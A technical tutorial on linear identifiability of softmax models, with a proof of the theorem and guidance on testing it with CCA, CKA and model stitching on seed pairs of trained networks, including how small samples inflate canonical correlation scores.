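# Testing linear identifiability with CCA, CKA and model stitching

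## What the theorem predicts about two trained models

Linear identifiability is a property of many neural networks that assign probabilities to a list of possible outputs, such as the next word of a text or the class of an image. Such a network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that is its internal representation of the input, and computes the probabilities from that vector in one simple final step. If two such networks assign the same probabilities on every input, then under a mild condition a single invertible matrix turns each vector of one network into the other network's vector for the same input. This holds even if the networks differ in architecture and in every weight.

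The property matters to researchers who study what networks have learned. Much of this research looks for concepts as directions in the representation, and a direction found in one network is of limited interest if the next training run lacks it. Two training runs from different random starting points produce vectors that look unrelated when compared number by number. But Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, certain linear structures appear either in all language models with a given output distribution or in none.

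That guarantee requires exactly equal predictions, which real training does not produce. Researchers therefore have to measure how close to linear the relation between two trained networks is, and they have mostly used three tools. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for matching directions in the two representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each network places close together. Model stitching feeds one network's representation into the remaining layers of the other and checks whether the combination still works. The tools can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, and explaining why requires the exact statement of the theorem.

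### The model family

A model in the family has two parts. The embedding function f maps an input x to a vector f(x) of m numbers, the embedding. In practice f is a deep network, and the theorem puts no limit on how complicated it may be. The unembedding function g holds one vector g(y), also of m numbers, for each of the k possible outputs y, which are labels in a classifier and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, a raw score. The softmax function turns the k logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

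p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all labels y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that many familiar models take this form. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the vector just before the final linear layer, and g(y) is that layer's row of weights for token y. BERT, which fills in masked words, also fits, with the masked sentence as x. An image classifier fits if f is everything up to the last linear layer. Contrastive predictive coding, a way of training on images without labels, is a less obvious example. The model sees one patch of an image and has to pick out the true companion patch from a set of distractors. Each candidate patch has its own vector g(y), and the softmax runs over the candidates instead of a fixed list of classes. Some well-known models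 don't fit, such as word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, because it applies a further nonlinearity to the score.

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding adds f(x)·c to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. The predictions therefore depend on the unembeddings only through their differences, so we can pick one label y₀ as a reference and work with g(y) − g(y₀).

Many final layers also add a bias, a separate constant for each logit. Roeder and colleagues absorb it by appending a constant 1 to f(x). Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that two models with identical outputs may then differ by a constant shift of the embeddings as well as by the linear map. Subtracting each model's mean embedding from its embeddings removes the shift, so the formulas below omit the bias.

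### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same embedding dimension m and the same k labels. Its only assumption is the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings f(x) to span all m dimensions and the unembedding differences g(y) − g(y₀) to do the same. Since k labels give only k − 1 differences, the condition needs at least m + 1 labels. GPT-2 has far more than that, with about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of roughly a thousand dimensions. A ten-class classifier with a 64-dimensional embedding has too few labels to meet the condition.

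Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give the cleanest statement. Suppose (f, g) satisfies the diversity condition. Then the two models assign equal probabilities to every label on every input if and only if there is one invertible matrix A such that

f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x, and

g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every label y,

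where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. Models in this relation are linearly equivalent.

The proof is short. If the probabilities agree, so do their ratios p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x). The softmax denominator is the same above and below the line, so it drops out, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

This is one linear equation for each label y. By the diversity condition there are m labels whose differences in (f, g) are linearly independent. Write these differences as the columns of an m × m matrix L, and the differences of (f′, g′) for the same labels as the columns of L′. The m equations then become one:

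Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

Because L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. A does not depend on x, so the same matrix relates the two models' representations at every input.

We still need to check that A is invertible. This follows immediately if L′ is also invertible, as Roeder and colleagues assumed. The weaker assumption of Nielsen and colleagues is also enough. If A were not invertible, every f(x) would lie in a smaller subspace, which contradicts the assumption that the embeddings of (f, g) span the whole space.

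For the unembeddings, we substitute A f′(x) for f(x) in the log-ratio equation. For any label y, the vector Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) − (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) is then orthogonal to f′(x) for every x. Because the vectors f′(x) span the space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so g′(y) − g′(y₀) = Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). Multiplying by the inverse of Aᵀ gives the second half of the theorem.

The converse is easy to prove. If an invertible matrix A acts on the embeddings and A⁻ᵀ acts on the unembedding differences, the two cancel in the inner product and no logit difference changes. So the predictions determine the embeddings up to an invertible linear transformation and no further.

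The original 2020 theorem is slightly weaker because it relates the unembeddings by some invertible matrix B without specifying how B relates to A. The later form requires B to be the inverse transpose of A, which a test that uses only embeddings cannot check.

### Two models with two-dimensional embeddings

This example applies the theorem with m = 2 and k = 3. The labels are 0, 1 and 2, with label 0 as the reference, and a and b are two inputs.

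| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding difference, label 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unembedding difference, label 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Embedding of input a | (1, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Embedding of input b | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |

On input a, Model 1 has logits 0, 1 and 2 relative to label 0. Model 2 has the same relative logits, since 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. Exponentiating gives 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 in both models. On input b, both models have relative logits 0, −1 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665.

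Here L is the identity matrix and L′ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so A equals L′. It doubles the first coordinate of each Model 2 embedding and halves the second, so it maps (0.5, 4) to (1, 2) and (−0.5, 2) to (−1, 1). The inverse transpose of A is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2, and it maps Model 2's unembedding differences, (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), to Model 1's, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Some matrix maps any two independent vectors in the plane to any other two, so finding one that fits two inputs is not evidence for the prediction. A third input tests it. Suppose Model 1 embeds an input c at (0, 3). The matrix A maps this to (0, 6), so Model 2 should embed c there. If Model 2 embedded it at (0, 5) instead, no single matrix would fit all three inputs. The models' predictions would also differ, with label 2 having probability 0.909 in Model 1 and 0.859 in Model 2. Similarly, in m dimensions,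 only inputs beyond the first m can count as evidence for a fitted map. A matrix computed from the unembeddings, by contrast, can be tested from the first input on, because it was not fitted to any embedding.

Roeder and colleagues drew the same picture with trained networks. They trained two word-prediction models with two-dimensional embeddings on the Billion Word dataset, a collection of English sentences, and plotted the vectors of a sample of words. The two clouds of points looked different, but a fitted linear map laid one over the other. They had deliberately chosen an easy case, with only two dimensions, a modest network and a very large dataset.

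### What the theorem leaves open

The matrix A need not be a rotation, so it need not preserve lengths or angles. In the example, the angle between the embeddings of a and b is about 72 degrees in Model 1 and about 21 degrees in Model 2. Judged by this angle, a and b are rather dissimilar in Model 1 and similar in Model 2, although the two models agree on every prediction. The theorem allows such pairs of models and does not imply that they are unusual. If trained networks do tend to agree on angles, something other than the theorem must explain it, such as the way training works.

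The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Its proof relies on the embedding entering the output through an inner product, but a hidden layer affects the output through further nonlinear layers. One network could store the cube of each number in another network's hidden layer, then take the cube root in the next layer. Both networks would produce the same output, but no matrix would map one hidden layer to the other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem. Two networks may well have similar hidden layers, but that similarity would neither confirm nor contradict linear identifiability.

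The conclusion is weaker without diversity. If we remove label 2 from the example, the only unembedding difference left is (1, 0) in Model 1, so the second coordinate of the embedding has no effect on the output. Replacing it with its square or with random noise would not change any probability. Marconato and colleagues proved that in such cases the embeddings are still linearly related once they are projected onto the directions that the inner products use. Their version also covers models with different m, provided that both have the same token vocabulary. The diversity condition is a real restriction for classifiers. In the conference version of their paper, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) called it an "interesting curiosity" that the result applies to supervised learning, since their subject was representation learning, where the set of possible outputs is usually large.

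The theorem's most important limit is its premise that the two models make equal predictions. This would hold if training were perfect, because two models that both maximize the likelihood of the data and can represent its true distribution must match that distribution, and therefore each other. Marconato and colleagues make this argument and give two reasons it can fail, even ignoring the difficulty of finding the optimum. First, a fixed m limits which distributions a model can express. Second, a softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so the model can approach the true distribution but never match it. In practice, as Nielsen and colleagues (2026) remark, independently trained models almost never make exactly equal predictions, even when trained on the same data.

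The theorem does not cover such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal predictions, as measured by KL divergence, a common measure of closeness, do not guarantee a nearly linear relation between the models' representations. The theorem is proved, so no measurement on trained networks, including a low similarity score, can refute it. An experiment can show whether its conclusion roughly holds for networks that only roughly meet its premise.

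The natural choice for such an experiment is a seed pair, two models with the same architecture, data and training recipe but different random seeds. The seed is the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The theorem allows f and f′ to have different architectures, but a seed pair automatically shares m and the label set, and it is as likely as any two separately trained models to reach similar predictions.

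### What a similarity score should ignore

A similarity score takes the embeddings of the same n inputs from two models and returns one number. Researchers must first decide which differences between the embeddings the score should ignore. A score's invariance is the set of transformations of a representation that leave the score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) order the common invariances by size in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such scores. Reordering the neurons is a special case of an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). Orthogonal transformations are a special case of invertible linear maps, and invertible linear maps are a special case of affine maps, which also allow a shift.

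A score's invariance determines which hypothesis it tests. A score that is invariant to only some of the transformations the theorem allows will be low for some linearly equivalent models, and one that is also invariant to other transformations will be high for some models that are not linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) conclude that a score should be invariant to exactly those transformations that leave the predictions unchanged. For the embeddings of this model family, these are the invertible linear maps, together with shifts if the final layer has a bias.

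*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), which introduced CKA as a way of comparing neural networks, argues that a similarity score should be invariant only to orthogonal transformations and uniform rescaling, not to every invertible linear transformation. If a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a score with full linear invariance gives the same value for every representation of full rank, whatever the networks have learned. The paper also argues that the relative scale of different directions matters, because gradient descent depends on it and networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on which directions carry the most variance. A score with full linear invariance discards this agreement.

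The practical point applies to any test of the theorem, and using enough inputs addresses it. The point about training is a good argument for measuring scale, but it does not bear on the theorem, because linearly equivalent models can differ in scale. For example, the two-dimensional pair above has a mean canonical correlation of 1, the highest possible value, and a CKA below 1 over any set of inputs whose embeddings vary in both dimensions.

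In model stitching, the experimenter sets the invariance by choosing the kind of layer that joins the two networks. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, freeze both networks and train a small layer between the lower part of one and the upper part of the other. Any difference this stitching layer can undo does not count. A linear layer seems to give the same invariance as CCA. But Bansal and colleagues train the layer to make the combined network perform its task well, so the representations need to match only in the directions that matter for performance. They regard this as a strength. Appending a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a stitching layer can simply drop them. But a test of linear identifiability loses information this way, since the theorem predicts agreement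 in all m dimensions, including those with little effect on the task.

| Tool | Differences that do not lower the score | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean canonical correlation) | Any invertible linear map, and a shift | Some linear map connects the two sets of embeddings |
| CKA (linear version) | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, and a shift | Both models give inputs the same pattern of similarities, up to scale |
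| Stitching (linear layer, trained on the task) | Any linear map, and anything the receiving layers do not need for the task | One model's representation holds what the other's remaining layers need, in a form that a linear map can deliver |

Mean canonical correlation comes closest to testing the theorem, though it too tests only part of it. Consider a hybrid model with the embeddings of Model 2 and the unembeddings of Model 1. Its embeddings are a linear map of Model 1's and its unembeddings are identical to Model 1's, so canonical correlation is perfect for both. Yet on input a the hybrid has relative logits 0, 0.5 and 4 and gives label 2 a probability of 0.954 instead of 0.665. The predictions differ because the embeddings have changed by a matrix but the unembeddings have not changed by its inverse transpose, a link that canonical correlation does not test. Nielsen and colleagues (2026)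 point out this gap and offer a stricter measure, which computes A from the unembeddings of the two models and then averages the squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x) over inputs and over the possible choices of labels. Under an assumption slightly stronger than diversity, this measure is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions.

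## Choosing the models, the layer and the inputs

A researcher can compute a similarity score for any two networks, at any layer and on any inputs. Most of these scores are irrelevant to linear identifiability, because the theorem covers only one layer of one family of models and requires a condition that many familiar networks don't meet. The researcher therefore needs to choose the networks and data before the score.

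### Counting the labels

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has an embedding of 512 numbers. When trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it has ten unembeddings and so only nine linearly independent differences between them. The other 503 dimensions of the embedding do not affect the predictions, so a low similarity score between the embeddings of two such classifiers would not conflict with the theorem.

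| Model | Dimensions | Labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 513 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a larger image collection | 512 | 1,000 | 513 |
| ResNet-50, a wider classifier, on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,049 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | about 30,000 | 769 |
| Pythia-160M, a small open language model | 768 | about 50,000 | 769 |

Enough labels do not guarantee diversity. Marconato and colleagues give an example with three labels in two dimensions, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three labels are enough for m = 2, but the differences from the first unembedding are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. A second model in the example keeps the unembeddings and the second coordinate of every embedding, but adds a cosine wave to the first coordinate. Both models make the same predictions, but no matrix maps one set of embeddings to the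 other.

Exact failures like this are unlikely when there are enough labels. Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild because random initial weights make the differences linearly independent with probability one. But this argument rules out only exact dependence, and almost dependent differences can cause problems nearly as serious.

### Checking rank and conditioning

Suppose the relative logits of two models differ by a small vector d(x). The equation from the proof becomes Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x) + d(x), and solving it gives

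f(x) = A f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ d(x).

The last term is the departure from linearity, and it can be as long as d(x) divided by the smallest singular value of L. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The smallest singular value can be tiny even when the matrix has full rank.

For example, if we shrink Model 1's unembedding difference for label 2 in the worked example from (0, 1) to (0, 0.01), the differences still span the plane. But an embedding of (1, 2) now gives label 2 a probability of 0.215, and an embedding of (1, 4) gives it 0.219. Two models could agree this closely on every input and still have embeddings with very different second coordinates.

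The unembeddings alone can mislead. Multiplying the second coordinate of every unembedding by 100, and dividing that of every embedding by 100, would restore the difference (0, 1) without changing any prediction. The weakness would simply have moved into the embeddings, which would now barely vary in that direction. A better check uses both:

1. Subtract the mean unembedding from every unembedding, and write the results as the columns of an m × k matrix U. They span the same space as the differences from a reference label.
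2. Write the embeddings of n inputs as the columns of an m × n matrix E, first subtracting their mean if the final layer has a bias.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀE, which holds the centered logits (each logit minus the average over labels, leaving out any bias).

The product has rank m exactly when U and E both have rank m, and its singular values are the same for linearly equivalent models. With 50,000 tokens the product is very large, but its nonzero singular values are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of the m × m matrix UUᵀEEᵀ.

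Dividing a singular value by √(nk) gives the root mean squared contribution of its direction to the logits. As a rough guide, this contribution should be well above the logit distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' centered logits. If it isn't, the predictions hardly constrain that direction, so a mismatch there is unsurprising.

### What remains identified when diversity fails

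For models that fail the condition, or that differ in width, Marconato and colleagues replace linear equivalence with a weaker relation, extended linear equivalence. Let F be the span of a model's embeddings and G the span of its unembedding differences, with orthogonal projections P_F and P_G. Define M as the image of the product P_F P_G, and N as the space perpendicular to every vector that this product sends to zero. Then

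f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = P_M f(x)·P_N (g(y) − g(y₀)),

so only the part of the embedding in M and the part of the unembedding difference in N affect the predictions. M and N have the same dimension, the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of UᵀE when E is not centered.

Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and two matrices B and C satisfy

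P_M f(x) = B P_M′ f′(x) and P_N (g(y) − g(y₀)) = C P_N′ (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every input and label, with BᵀC = P_M′ P_N′. B is invertible as a map from M′ to M, and C as a map from N′ to N. Under diversity all the projections are the identity, and the last condition makes C the inverse transpose of B, as in the original theorem.

In a classifier with few labels, the embeddings usually span the whole space, so M and N both equal G. The projection then needs only the singular value decomposition of U. The r left singular vectors with non-negligible singular values form the columns of a matrix Q, and the r numbers Qᵀf(x) replace each embedding f(x). For CIFAR-10, r is 9. The other model's embeddings are projected in the same way with its own unembeddings, and the two sets of projected embeddings are then compared.

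If the embeddings do not span the space either, the left singular vectors of P_F P_G with nonzero singular values form a basis of M, and the corresponding right singular vectors form a basis of N. The intersection of F and G can't safely replace M or N. For example, two different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at the origin, but nonzero vectors on them have a nonzero inner product unless the lines are perpendicular.

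Projection makes the comparison fair, but the comparison then shows little beyond how similar the logits are. Projecting a ResNet-18 embedding leaves nine numbers, which are an invertible linear function of the ten centered logits, since those sum to zero and so have nine degrees of freedom. If two classifiers have nearly equal logits, their projected embeddings must therefore be nearly linearly related. The same is true of language models that meet the diversity condition, except that it applies to their whole embeddings, without projection.

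Under diversity, a model's effective complexity equals its width. Two models of different widths that both meet this condition therefore cannot make exactly the same predictions, however they are trained, so the extended theorem's premise fails for them. For models with different vocabularies, Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the shared tokens, but they have not proved it.

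### The layer

The theorem applies to the embedding, the vector that enters the final linear map. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this is the output of the final layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. It is easy to use the unnormalized vector by mistake. Normalization cancels that vector's overall length, so two models with the same predictions could have unnormalized vectors whose lengths vary from input to input in unrelated ways, and no single matrix would relate them.

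Normalization also removes a dimension. Subtracting the mean from each vector makes its coordinates sum to zero, and the learned scale and offset only tilt and shift the hyperplane containing the vectors. The centered embeddings of a 768-dimensional model therefore span at most 767 dimensions. One zero singular value is expected in such a model, but any method that inverts the covariance matrix must drop that direction first.

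BERT has a dense layer, a nonlinearity and a normalization between its last transformer layer and the final linear map. Its embedding is the output of this extra stage at the position of a masked word. The more familiar output of the last transformer layer comes too early, before the nonlinearity. One check that catches all these mistakes is to multiply the extracted vectors by the unembedding matrix, add any bias, and compare the result with the model's logits.

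### The pair

Pairs of models that differ only in their random seed are the best choice, because models that differ in size or training data are less likely to make similar predictions. Roeder and colleagues instead compared four GPT-2 models of different widths.

Few researchers can afford to train many language models from scratch, so public suites of retrained models are valuable. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 BERT-Base models that differ in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. Each was trained for two million steps on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For five of the runs, the release includes 28 checkpoints saved during training.

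For next-token prediction, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, the first saved before training. The seeds change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

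At 160 million parameters, the suite also has three runs that vary only the data and three that vary only the initial weights. The data-only runs share the same initial weights, which may explain some of their similarity. Testing whether independent starting points lead to the same representation therefore requires pairs with different initial weights.

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy, so a comparison should report them separately. At every smaller size, accuracy dropped between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this drop to an explanation from earlier work on small language models, a mismatch between narrow representations and the high rank of the unembedding matrix. This possible mismatch is a good reason to run the rank check on the exact checkpoint under study.

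Even models that differ only in their random seed meet the premise of equal predictions only roughly. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. This may overstate the difference in predictions, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer when a model is unsure. A comparison of embeddings should therefore include the KL divergence or logit distance between the models' outputs on the same inputs.

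van der Wal and colleagues also found that token representations stay similar across seeds. Their evidence comes from classifiers trained on a weighted mix of all layers, though, so it is not a test of the theorem.

Twenty-five runs make 300 pairs and ten runs make 45, but these pairs are not independent observations, since each run appears in many of them. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap addresses the related problem of averaging a model's performance over seeds. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples with replacement and recomputes the average each time. The same idea works for similarity scores if one resamples models instead of pairs and discards any pair that matches a model with itself. However, their proof only covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, so it doesn't apply to mean canonical correlation.

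### The inputs

The inputs should come from the models' training distribution, because training pushes the two sets of predictions together only on that distribution. They should also vary enough for their embeddings to span the embedding space. A thousand versions of one sentence template would probably not be enough.

Ideally, neither model has seen the inputs in training, and the inputs used for scoring were not used to fit the linear map. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Roeder and colleagues applied canonical correlation analysis to training data, and *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) reports all its alignment errors on data that the models had seen in training.

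How much it matters whether the inputs come from the training set depends on the model. Two image classifiers may train on each image hundreds of times, until both give the correct label nearly all the probability. Their agreement on those images may not extend to new ones. The PolyPythias runs took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, roughly one pass through the data, so the gap between training inputs and new ones is probably smaller. But they used a version of the dataset that still contains duplicates, so a document that looks new may have a copy in the training set.

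A language model produces one embedding per token, so a hundred documents of 2,048 tokens yield more than 200,000 embeddings. These embeddings are not independent, because tokens in one document share a topic and a style, and each token's context contains the contexts of all the tokens before it. If neighboring tokens are divided between the fitting and scoring sets, the map is scored on near-copies of the embeddings it was fitted to. Each document should therefore go entirely into one set, and error bars should come from resampling whole documents. Taking only a few positions from each of many documents gives more variety for the same number of embeddings.

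### Control models

An untrained network indicates how much of the similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs alone. Two networks with random weights still compute their vectors from the same tokens, and a linear map can exploit whatever information both happen to preserve. The first checkpoints in PolyPythias serve this purpose, except among the data-only runs, where they are identical. The MultiBERTs checkpoints begin at step 20,000, so a researcher has to draw fresh weights from the published recipe, a truncated normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. (Shuffling the inputs of one model is a different baseline, for chance agreement in a finite sample.)

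The other useful control is a trained model outside the theorem's family, such as a masked autoencoder. It hides parts of an image and reconstructs them through a nonlinear decoder, so its representation does not enter the output through a single inner product. Nelson and colleagues fitted linear maps between pairs of such models and measured the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. The error was 0.036 for one pair and 0.048 for another, compared with 0.131 for two Pythia-160M models with different seeds. This comparison across kinds of model is rough, because a single outlying vector can shrink the fraction. Still, the masked autoencoders aligned at least as well as the Pythia models, which belong to the theorem's family.

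The theorem does not cover autoencoders, so this is not evidence against it. But this does mean that good alignment between two language models is weak evidence that the theorem explains their alignment. Nelson and colleagues also proved that representations passed to a nonlinear decoder are nearly identifiable up to rotation, reflection and shift, if the outputs are identifiable and the decoder roughly preserves small distances. A masked autoencoder may therefore be a poor negative control, since a different theorem could explain its alignment.

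A classifier with too few labels to constrain its whole embedding offers a cleaner control within a single pair of networks. The theorem constrains the nine dimensions of a ResNet-18 embedding that affect the predictions and leaves the other 503 free, while the architecture, data and training are the same for both parts. A researcher can score alignment on the nine constrained dimensions and then on the nine highest-variance directions of the remainder, so that the fitted maps have equal freedom. If the remainder aligns just as well, the theorem cannot explain the agreement there.

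## Measuring linear agreement with canonical correlation

Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the oldest of the three tools, in 1936 as a way to relate two sets of measurements of the same subjects. Here the subjects are the n inputs, and the measurements are the coordinates of f(x) and f′(x). CCA finds one direction in each embedding space so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair whose positions are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has m pairs. The m correlations are the canonical correlations, and the usual score is their mean.

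### The procedure

Linear algebra gives all m pairs at once:

1. Write the embeddings of the n inputs as the columns of two m × n matrices, E and E′, and subtract from each row its mean.
2. Orthonormalize the rows. That is, replace E with Q = (EEᵀ)^(−1/2) E, whose rows are orthogonal and have length 1, and replace E′ with Q′ in the same way.
3. Compute the singular values of the m × m matrix QQ′ᵀ. These are the canonical correlations, and they lie between 0 and 1.
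4. Average them.

Each row of E lists one coordinate's values on all n inputs, so it is a vector in an n-dimensional space. The m rows of E span a subspace, and so do the rows of E′. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The orthonormalizing step gives every direction of the embedding the same variance, however little it had before, so CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map.

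If the model ends in a layer normalization, the average runs over the m − 1 directions that still have variance. Klabunde and colleagues list two averages, the mean canonical correlation and the mean squared canonical correlation. The second is never larger than the first and is often much smaller, so it matters which one a paper reports.

### Why a mean of 1 implies an affine map

No canonical correlation exceeds 1, so the mean is 1 only if all of them are.

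Suppose f(x) = A f′(x) + c for an invertible matrix A and a constant vector c. Centering removes c and leaves E = AE′. The rows of E and E′ then span the same subspace, and Q and Q′ are orthonormal bases of it. One basis is a rotation or reflection of the other, so Q = RQ′ for an orthogonal matrix R. Then QQ′ᵀ = R, and its singular values are all 1 because R is orthogonal.

Conversely, suppose that all the singular values are 1. Then R = QQ′ᵀ is orthogonal, and

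‖Q − RQ′‖² = m + m − 2 tr(RᵀQQ′ᵀ) = 2m − 2 tr(RᵀR) = 0,

so Q = RQ′. Undoing the orthonormalization gives E = AE′ with A = (EEᵀ)^(1/2) R (E′E′ᵀ)^(−1/2), which is invertible. Adding the means back gives an affine map from f′ to f.

This makes CCA the direct test of the theorem's statement about embeddings. But the argument concerns only the n inputs in the sample, and with few inputs a perfect affine fit may be unavoidable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, no single matrix fitted all three inputs when Model 2 embedded input c at (0, 5) instead of (0, 6). But CCA also allows a shift, and an affine map can take any three points in a plane that are not on a line to any other three. CCA would therefore still return a mean of 1, and detecting the mismatch would require at least a fourth input.

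### How small samples inflate the score

The same thing happens in milder form whenever n is not much larger than m. After centering, the rows of E and E′ lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If 2m exceeds n − 1, two m-dimensional subspaces of this space must share at least 2m − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension produces a canonical correlation of exactly 1. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) explains this geometry and concludes that the largest correlation is then useless, whatever the true relation between the two sets of variables. With m = 768 and n = 1,000, at least 2 × 768 − 999 = 537 of the correlations must equal 1.

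The average inflation has a simple formula. Suppose we shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that each embedding f(x) sits next to the embedding f′ of a random other input. The sum of the squared canonical correlations equals tr(PP′), where P = QᵀQ and P′ = Q′ᵀQ′ are the projections onto the two subspaces. Averaging P′ over all orderings of the inputs gives m/(n − 1) times the projection that subtracts the mean, since no other matrix with zero row sums and trace m looks the same in every ordering. The expected sum is therefore m × m/(n − 1), and the expected mean of the squares is

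m/(n − 1), as long as m is at most n − 1.

This holds for shuffled embeddings with any distribution. For independent Gaussian data, Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017) state a limiting distribution for the individual correlations in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, and trace it to the statistician K. W. Wachter. When the widths are equal and c = m/(n − 1) is below one half, the squared correlations spread over the whole range from 0 to 4c(1 − c). The table applies these results to two unrelated representations with m = 768.

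| Inputs | Correlations forced to 1 | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 537 | 0.769 | 0.825 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.549 | 0.973 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.338 | 0.721 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.237 | 0.533 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.175 |

The mean correlation falls slowly as the number of inputs n grows, roughly as 1/√n. With 10,000 inputs, or thirteen per dimension, unrelated models still have a score of 0.24.

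Sample estimates of real correlations are inflated too. Bao and colleagues simulated vectors of 500 and 1,000 dimensions with 5,000 samples and only four correlated directions, whose true squared correlations were 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. The sample values were about 0.66, 0.60, 0.54 and 0.50. Unrelated directions also reach 0.50 at these sizes, so the weakest real correlation could not be distinguished from them. A seed pair probably shares many more than four directions, so these specific values don't apply to it, but the upward bias does.

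Canonical correlations also depend on the models' widths. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that they tend to rise with the number of variables, so they can't show which of two analyses with different numbers of variables is better. By the formula above, two unrelated 2,048-dimensional models have a mean squared correlation of 0.41 on 5,000 inputs, compared with 0.15 for two unrelated 768-dimensional models.

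### Correcting for sample size

The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. For a language model, these should come from more documents, since 100,000 tokens from fifty documents may behave like a much smaller sample.

A shuffled baseline measures the inflation on the actual data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn it into a corrected score that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. They shuffle one model's inputs at least 200 times, compute the score each time, and take as the threshold τ the value that only 5 percent of the scores exceed (they include the observed score in the ranking). The corrected score is

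(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. A perfect score stays at 1. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, τ is about 0.825, so a raw mean canonical correlation of 0.90 shrinks to about 0.43. Shuffling leaves the rows of Q′ orthonormal, so the orthonormalization needs doing only once, but every shuffle still requires a new set of singular values.

The baseline assumes that if the two models' representations are unrelated, every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. Tokens within documents violate this assumption. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as moving whole groups. For text, one could pair each document in the first model with a different document of equal length in the second, keeping the tokens in order. Both models may encode a token's position, and this shuffle keeps that shared information in the baseline.

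The shuffled baseline is easy to beat. In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of vision and language models had significantly similar representations by this kind of test. Shuffling simulates two models with nothing in common, which nobody expects of a seed pair. The size of the corrected score is therefore more informative than its p-value, and an untrained network is still a better control than shuffling.

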